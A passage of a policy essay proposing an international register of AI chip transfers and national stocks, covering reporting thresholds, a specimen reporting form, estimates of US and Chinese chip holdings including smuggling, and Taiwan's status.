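| Nvidia B300 | 5 | 200 | 313 |

A limit based on TPP alone would let a government import 5,000 H20s without reporting them. Scher and colleagues guard against this by also covering any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which takes only 14 H20s.

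The American figure seems about right for a yearly register, with the bandwidth limit as an alternative, so that a transfer counts if it reaches either. The draft treaty's lower limit suits inspectors looking for hidden training, but it would add thousands of small purchases to a list of national totals. The minimum should apply to the year's total trade with each partner country. If it applied to single shipments, a company could import 700 H100s a month, or 8,400 over the year, and none of them would appear in the register.

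### One chip, four countries

Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 AI chips in Taiwan. Nvidia, which designed the chips, buys them from TSMC and pays a plant in Mexico to build them into servers. Nvidia then sells the servers to a company in Norway for its data centre, and a company in India rents them over the internet. The chips never enter the United States.

| Rule | Taiwan | Mexico | Norway | India | United States |
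|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Export to Mexico | Import from Taiwan, export to Norway | Import from Mexico | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ownership | Export to the United States | Nothing | Import from the United States | Nothing | Import from Taiwan, export to Norway |
| Use | Nothing | Nothing | Computing supplied to India | Computing received from Norway | Nothing |

A location-based rule counts a transfer each time chips cross a border. Customs officers on both sides already have documents for each crossing, so the exporter's and importer's reports can be matched. The rule's main fault is double counting. If 10,000 chips go from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly and are then exported again, they appear as 20,000 exports. To correct for this, states can mark each delivery on the form as being for use or for assembly, and UN staff can leave the assembly deliveries out of the world total.

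An ownership test is closest to the arms register's rule about title and control, applied to companies, but it produces odd results. The United States would report importing and exporting chips that never entered the country, while Mexico would report nothing. Norway would not report importing chips that an American cloud company bought for its own data centre there.

A rule based on use would give the best picture of who can train models, and American policy has moved in this direction. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the new controls on rented computing as bringing them closer into line with controls on physical shipments. Under the rule, a data centre that changes customers may need a licence even if no chip moves. The rule also takes into account where the customer's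 ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese group owned an Indian customer, BIS would treat the computing as going to China.

Use is also the hardest thing to report. A customer may rent 10,000 chips in January and none in June, so operators would have to keep logs and report either an average or chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple log that lists the size and purpose of each job, but they think an operator could probably falsify it. They also warn that an operator could split one large job to make it look like several. Belfield suggests that allied governments start with working groups on how to report and share data about data centres.

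Location seems the best basis for a register of transfers because two governments can check it independently. A workable definition might be that a transfer takes place when an AI chip, loose or inside other equipment, moves from one customs territory to another for use, assembly or resale, regardless of who owns it before and after. Chips that only pass through a port, or are sent away for repair and returned, would not count. Rented access to chips would need a separate yearly table because the chips don't move.

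The words "inside other equipment" matter because most AI chips reach their users in servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also covers chips built into other equipment. An exporter can't avoid the rule by putting American chips in a foreign-made machine, however small the chips' share of the machine's value.

The same definition would apply to re-exports. If the Norwegian company sold 2,000 of the chips to a buyer in Turkey two years later, Norway would report an export and Turkey an import. Total exports over several years would then count those chips twice, but each country's net imports would still be correct.

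### A specimen form

The sample form below shows how Mexico might report the shipment of 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s to Norway. The figures are made up. Norway's import form would have the same fields, with Mexico as the other country.

| Field | First entry | Second entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting country, direction and year | Mexico, exports, 2026 | Mexico, exports, 2026 | Identifies the matching import report |
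| Other country | Norway | Norway | Shows where the chips went, whatever the billing address |
| Chip model and version | Nvidia H100 SXM | Nvidia H20 | Lets readers calculate any other unit |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 30,000 | The basic entry for comparing both reports |
| Equipment shipped | 1,250 servers | 3,750 servers | Explains differences from customs statistics, which count servers |
| Total processing performance | 158.24 million | 71.04 million | Indicates capacity for training |
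| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 33,500 | 120,000 | Indicates capacity for running models |
| Delivered for | Use | Use | Prevents double counting of chips sent for assembly |
| Place of manufacture | Taiwan | Taiwan | Connects the delivery with the factory |
| Headquarters of the new owner's parent company | Norway | United States | Shows foreign-owned chips |
| New or used | New | New | Separates re-exports from new supply |
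| Remarks | 800 chips left on 29 December | None | Explains likely mismatches |

Most of this information already exists in some form. Applicants for American licences must add up the TPP of the chips in each item and attach a purchase order, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations. But where American parts go into foreign products, some applicants can write "Various" for the country or "Unknown" for the quantity on the licence form. A register could not accept either answer, because nobody could match it with another country's report.

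A chip's version matters because makers sometimes sell different products under one name. The H100, for example, also comes as a plug-in card with lower performance than the SXM type in the specimen. BIS requires anyone applying to sell chips to China to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and states could give the same explanation in the remarks of a chip register.

Officials would fill in the two performance totals using the UN's published table, or the online form could fill them in automatically. A government unwilling to name its models could leave the model and number fields blank and report only the totals.

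"Place of manufacture" is deliberately vaguer than the arms form's "state of origin". Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, alongside China, and a form for chip transfers could likewise refer to places and customs territories rather than states. China might still object, but it has accepted this wording in trade for more than twenty years.

Both countries should report a transfer for the year in which the goods leave the exporting country. The departure date appears on the shipping documents that both sides receive. The UN's arms experts never agreed on such a rule. In the specimen, the 800 chips that left Mexico on 29 December belong in both countries' reports for 2026, even though they were still at sea on New Year's Eve.

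## From reported transfers to national stocks, and which states would have to report

A rival government can't work out how many AI chips a country has from a list of deliveries alone. It has to take the previous year's stock, add imports and domestic production, and subtract exports and the chips that operators retire. The table shows this calculation for an invented year in H100-equivalents, which express a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.

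| | Transfers-only register | Actual stock |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Imports | +60,000 | +60,000 |
| Home production | Not reported | +50,000 |
| Exports | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Retirements | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 145,000 | 195,000 |

The register misses 50,000 of the 195,000, or about a quarter. The error accumulates. If the next two years were the same, the register would show 235,000 and the country would have 385,000, so the register would miss 39 percent.

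A register of transfers wouldn't record the starting stock or retirements either, but these matter less at present. According to *AI chips*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's purchases grew at that rate, chips bought in the past three years would make up about 94 percent of all the computing power it had ever bought. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, and at this rate of growth, assuming three years rather than six would change the estimated stock little. A register could therefore start from zero and give a reasonable total three years later. If sales levelled off, retirements would matter as much for chips as they did for Greece's tanks.

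### China's chips and America's

China shows how much a transfers-only register can miss. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of what Chinese users had acquired by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates legal Nvidia purchases and smuggling separately, and its sales data cover Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia imports since 2022 | 400,000 | – |
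| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Huawei chips, 2024–2025 | 710,000 | 580,000–860,000 |
| Cambricon chips, 2024–2025 | about 35,000 | – |
| Total | about 1.8 million | – |

A register of declared transfers would show 400,000, less than a quarter of the total. If China also reported its domestic production, which few large arms producers do for weapons, the figure would rise to about 1.15 million, and the rest of the total is smuggled.

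"Home production" can include chips with foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's main 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The chip would count as Chinese in a register of finished chips, much as Russian-designed fighters assembled in India count as Indian in the arms Register. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Only about 240,000 of them would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that leading AI chips need, and another 750,000 would use a slower kind that Chinese factories can also supply. A rival would want to know how many chips depend on foreign memory, because China's stockpile of it is running out.

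Legal imports for 2026 are hard to assign to one territory. A US House committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland (cited in Crawford, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, 2026). Trade statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so the chips could appear as Hong Kong's imports, or in nobody's report if officials regarded them as goods in transit. Either way, China's stock would grow by about a third if the government let them in.

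The United States is in the opposite position. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10 percent in China. That would be about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. Most of these chips came from Taiwanese factories, so they crossed a border and would appear in a register of transfers.

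The United States would reveal most of its chip stock through its imports, while China could leave out all the chips it makes. This reverses the imbalance that importers complained about in 1991.

American import figures would have to include chips inside other equipment. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, found that reported chip imports and domestic production accounted for only half of American consumption of all kinds of chips in 2023. Much of the rest presumably arrived inside finished products.

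China's unreported chips would barely affect a world total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's output. Google's chip supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million in the third quarter, more than China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. But a register meant to reassure rival states has to be accurate about each one, and its figure for China would be off by a factor of four.

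### How researchers estimate the stock

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's AI hardware revenue. It divides that revenue among chip models, using what executives have told investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. The count therefore depends on the accuracy of the price estimate. Revenue of $100 billion means 4 million chips at $25,000 each, but about 3.3 million at $30,000.

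Nvidia's chief executive said that, outside China, the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one by October 2025. This disclosure allows a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates, which were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel, so the estimated total is only about 2 percent low. The match is good, but the test is not fully independent, because the researchers took the executive's statement into account when they settled on prices.

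Epoch AI knows much less about Huawei and relies on outside analysts. Their estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, by the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's own estimate is 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. That range looks narrow given how much its sources disagree, although the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

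Estimates for 2026 show the same disagreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that exporting a million chips, mostly H200s, would give Chinese developers about four times what China could make at home that year. This implies domestic production of around 250,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei alone. Part of the difference may come from how each organization treats chips with foreign or slower memory.

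Researchers can check sales figures against physical evidence. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the industry's supply of memory, silicon wafers and packaging with the amounts needed for the estimated number of chips. Researchers can also use electricity as a check. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out chips, had 850 megawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2025. At the ratio of computing to power in a large Texas data centre, that would support 734,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 781,000 Epoch AI had estimated using another method.

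Smuggling is the weakest part of the calculation, with a high estimate more than five times the low one. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, which is within that range. Some of the evidence comes from comparing two countries' records, the same check that the arms Register relies on. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At $30,000 a chip, the difference would be about 100,000 chips. Customs data can't prove that the servers contained AI chips, but the case shows that comparing reports can sometimes expose a diversion after the first sale, if the final importer records what arrived.

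Estimates of national shares of AI computing agree on the ranking but less on the numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known computing clusters and put the United States at about 75 percent and China at 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. A Federal Reserve analysis (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so little is public.

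For the United States, this work already does nearly as much for chips as SIPRI's does for arms, because listed companies have to publish accounts. For China, adding up the low and high ends of the estimates gives a range of 1.3 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That is enough to show that China is far behind, but not to contradict an official figure unless it was wildly wrong. Much of the public work also comes from one group, whose datasets build on one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Because outsiders know least about China's stock, an official Chinese figure would add the most information, but it would also be the hardest for them to check.

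### The few places that matter

Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the trade in sensitive nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

| Step | Who dominates | Whose report would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with roughly 60 percent of AI computing power, and Google, with about a fifth | The United States |
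| Manufacture | TSMC, which makes most leading chips | Taiwan |
| Assembly into servers | Many contract manufacturers | Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia and others |
| Purchase | Five American companies, which own 71 percent of the stock | The United States |
| Final location | The United States (72 percent) and China (about 10 percent) | The United States and China |

The five buyers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That share is close to the 72 percent located in the United States only by coincidence, since these companies also run data centres abroad.

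Assembly is the hardest step to measure because trade statistics mix AI servers with other computers, which can make the figures misleading. In 2024, for example, China accounted for 40.5 percent of exports of data-processing machines, according to the World Trade Atlas website, but Chinese factories make only a small share of the world's AI chips.

Reports from the United States and China on the chips they import and make would cover about four-fifths of the computing power. Taiwan's export figures would provide a check on most of the American total. Reports from these three could cover a larger share of the chip stock than dozens of submissions to the UN Register cover of the arms trade.

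Universal membership would add little to that total, because most UN members would file nil reports. It would help more with tracking diversion, because the countries that smugglers use are often small buyers. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, matter far more to an estimate of China's stock than to one of the world's. A sensible founding group would therefore include the main producers and buyers, the places that assemble servers, and the trading hubs, perhaps ten or twelve governments. Others could join later, and until then exporters' reports would show much of what they bought.

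### Taiwan's exports

The arms Register covers only transfers between UN member states, which excludes Taiwan. When the United States listed Taiwan as a customer, China stopped reporting for nearly a decade. Taiwan's trade would be harder to leave out of a chip register. Taiwan has overtaken mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States, largely because of AI hardware, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026).

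Importers could report what they receive from Taiwan without Taiwan reporting anything. UN-based trade statistics offer a precedent for how to label these transfers. The World Trade Atlas explains that BACI, a widely used trade database, lists Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". That category had the largest share of world chip exports in 2024, at 23.9 percent. The method would be easy to start, but nobody could check the importers' figures against Taiwan's, and Taiwan's deliveries to countries outside the register would go unrecorded.

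American chip designers could fill some of these gaps. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a company has its headquarters and where production takes place. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. If the United States reported worldwide deliveries of the chips its companies design, its reports would cover roughly nine-tenths of the computing power sold, including chips that go straight from Taiwan to Europe. But the whole register would then depend on one government, which ordered its own withdrawal from the arms Register in January 2026. Liu and Turobov also caution that having a company's headquarters doesn't by itself give a government control over what the company does elsewhere.

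The most complete solution is to set up the register outside the UN and let Taiwan submit its own figures as a customs territory, its status in the World Trade Organization. China might reject this arrangement for goods with military uses, and might not want to give Taiwan another seat in an international body.

If China refused, Taiwan's customs agency could still send its export data to the register's staff through a side arrangement. The staff would compare the data with importers' reports and publish only the differences, under the neutral heading. Governments could start with importers' reports and add this comparison later, so the dispute over Taiwan's status need not delay the rest of the register.

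### Why governments might report or refuse

Even if both countries filled in the same form, the United States would learn much more from China's report than China would from the American one, because researchers can already estimate American purchases fairly well from company accounts. China has also never reported its holdings or national production to the arms Register, and smuggling gives it a further reason to withhold a figure for its stock of chips. If it declared a stock of 1.8 million H100-equivalents but only 1.15 million from legal imports and its own factories, the other 650,000 would appear to have been smuggled.

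China might still report if it thought Washington was overestimating its stock and using the estimate to justify tighter controls. The reasoning behind the arms Register is that publishing figures calms a rival that has overestimated them. But a low figure would reveal a weakness, and American officials could take it as proof that the controls were working.

Belfield suggests offering access to advanced chips as the incentive to join AI agreements. This would probably work for Malaysia or the Gulf states, which depend on American chips and would like to show that they aren't passing them on. The incentive is weaker for China, whose government has left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong while it promotes domestic chips.

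Companies' objection that national totals reveal their business is reasonable for a small country with one large buyer. It is less convincing for the United States, where researchers already publish estimates for individual companies, such as about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google. Delaying the reports offers some protection but makes the figures less useful. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, a stock measured on 31 December would be nearly 50% larger by 31 May, the arms Register's deadline.

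Chips in military and intelligence data centres are a more serious obstacle. Governments could leave them out if they disclosed the omission, as Japan does with its missiles. At present this would probably exclude only a small part of the total stock, because a few companies own so much of it. Armed forces can also rent chips from those companies, however. The reports would therefore show the approximate size of a country's civilian stock but give no reliable information about military use.

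Gathering this information would take little extra work. The five large American buyers plus CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI own close to four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so seven companies could give the US government most of what it needed for a stock figure. Customs agencies already handle the import declarations.

### Making reporting last

Many governments stopped reporting to the arms Register because they gained little from it and because reporting depended on an official remembering to do it. A chip register would last longer if customs agencies gave AI chips their own code and sent the totals to the register automatically. Reports would then continue unless an official decided to stop them.

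Governments also need a reason to care whether others report. Supplier countries could consider a buyer's reporting record when deciding on export licences, which would give trading hubs a lasting incentive to take part. Participants should meet every year to ask about gaps and sudden increases, since the arms Register never had a forum for such questions and some of its early supporters lost interest.

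The United States and China might prefer to exchange stock figures simultaneously, with the register's staff holding each submission until the other arrived. Neither government would have to report first, but either could block both reports by sending nothing. It would be safer to hold back only the stock figures and publish transfers as they came in. If one of the two later withdrew, reports from Taiwan and the assembly countries would still show most of the chips it imported, though not the ones it made at home.
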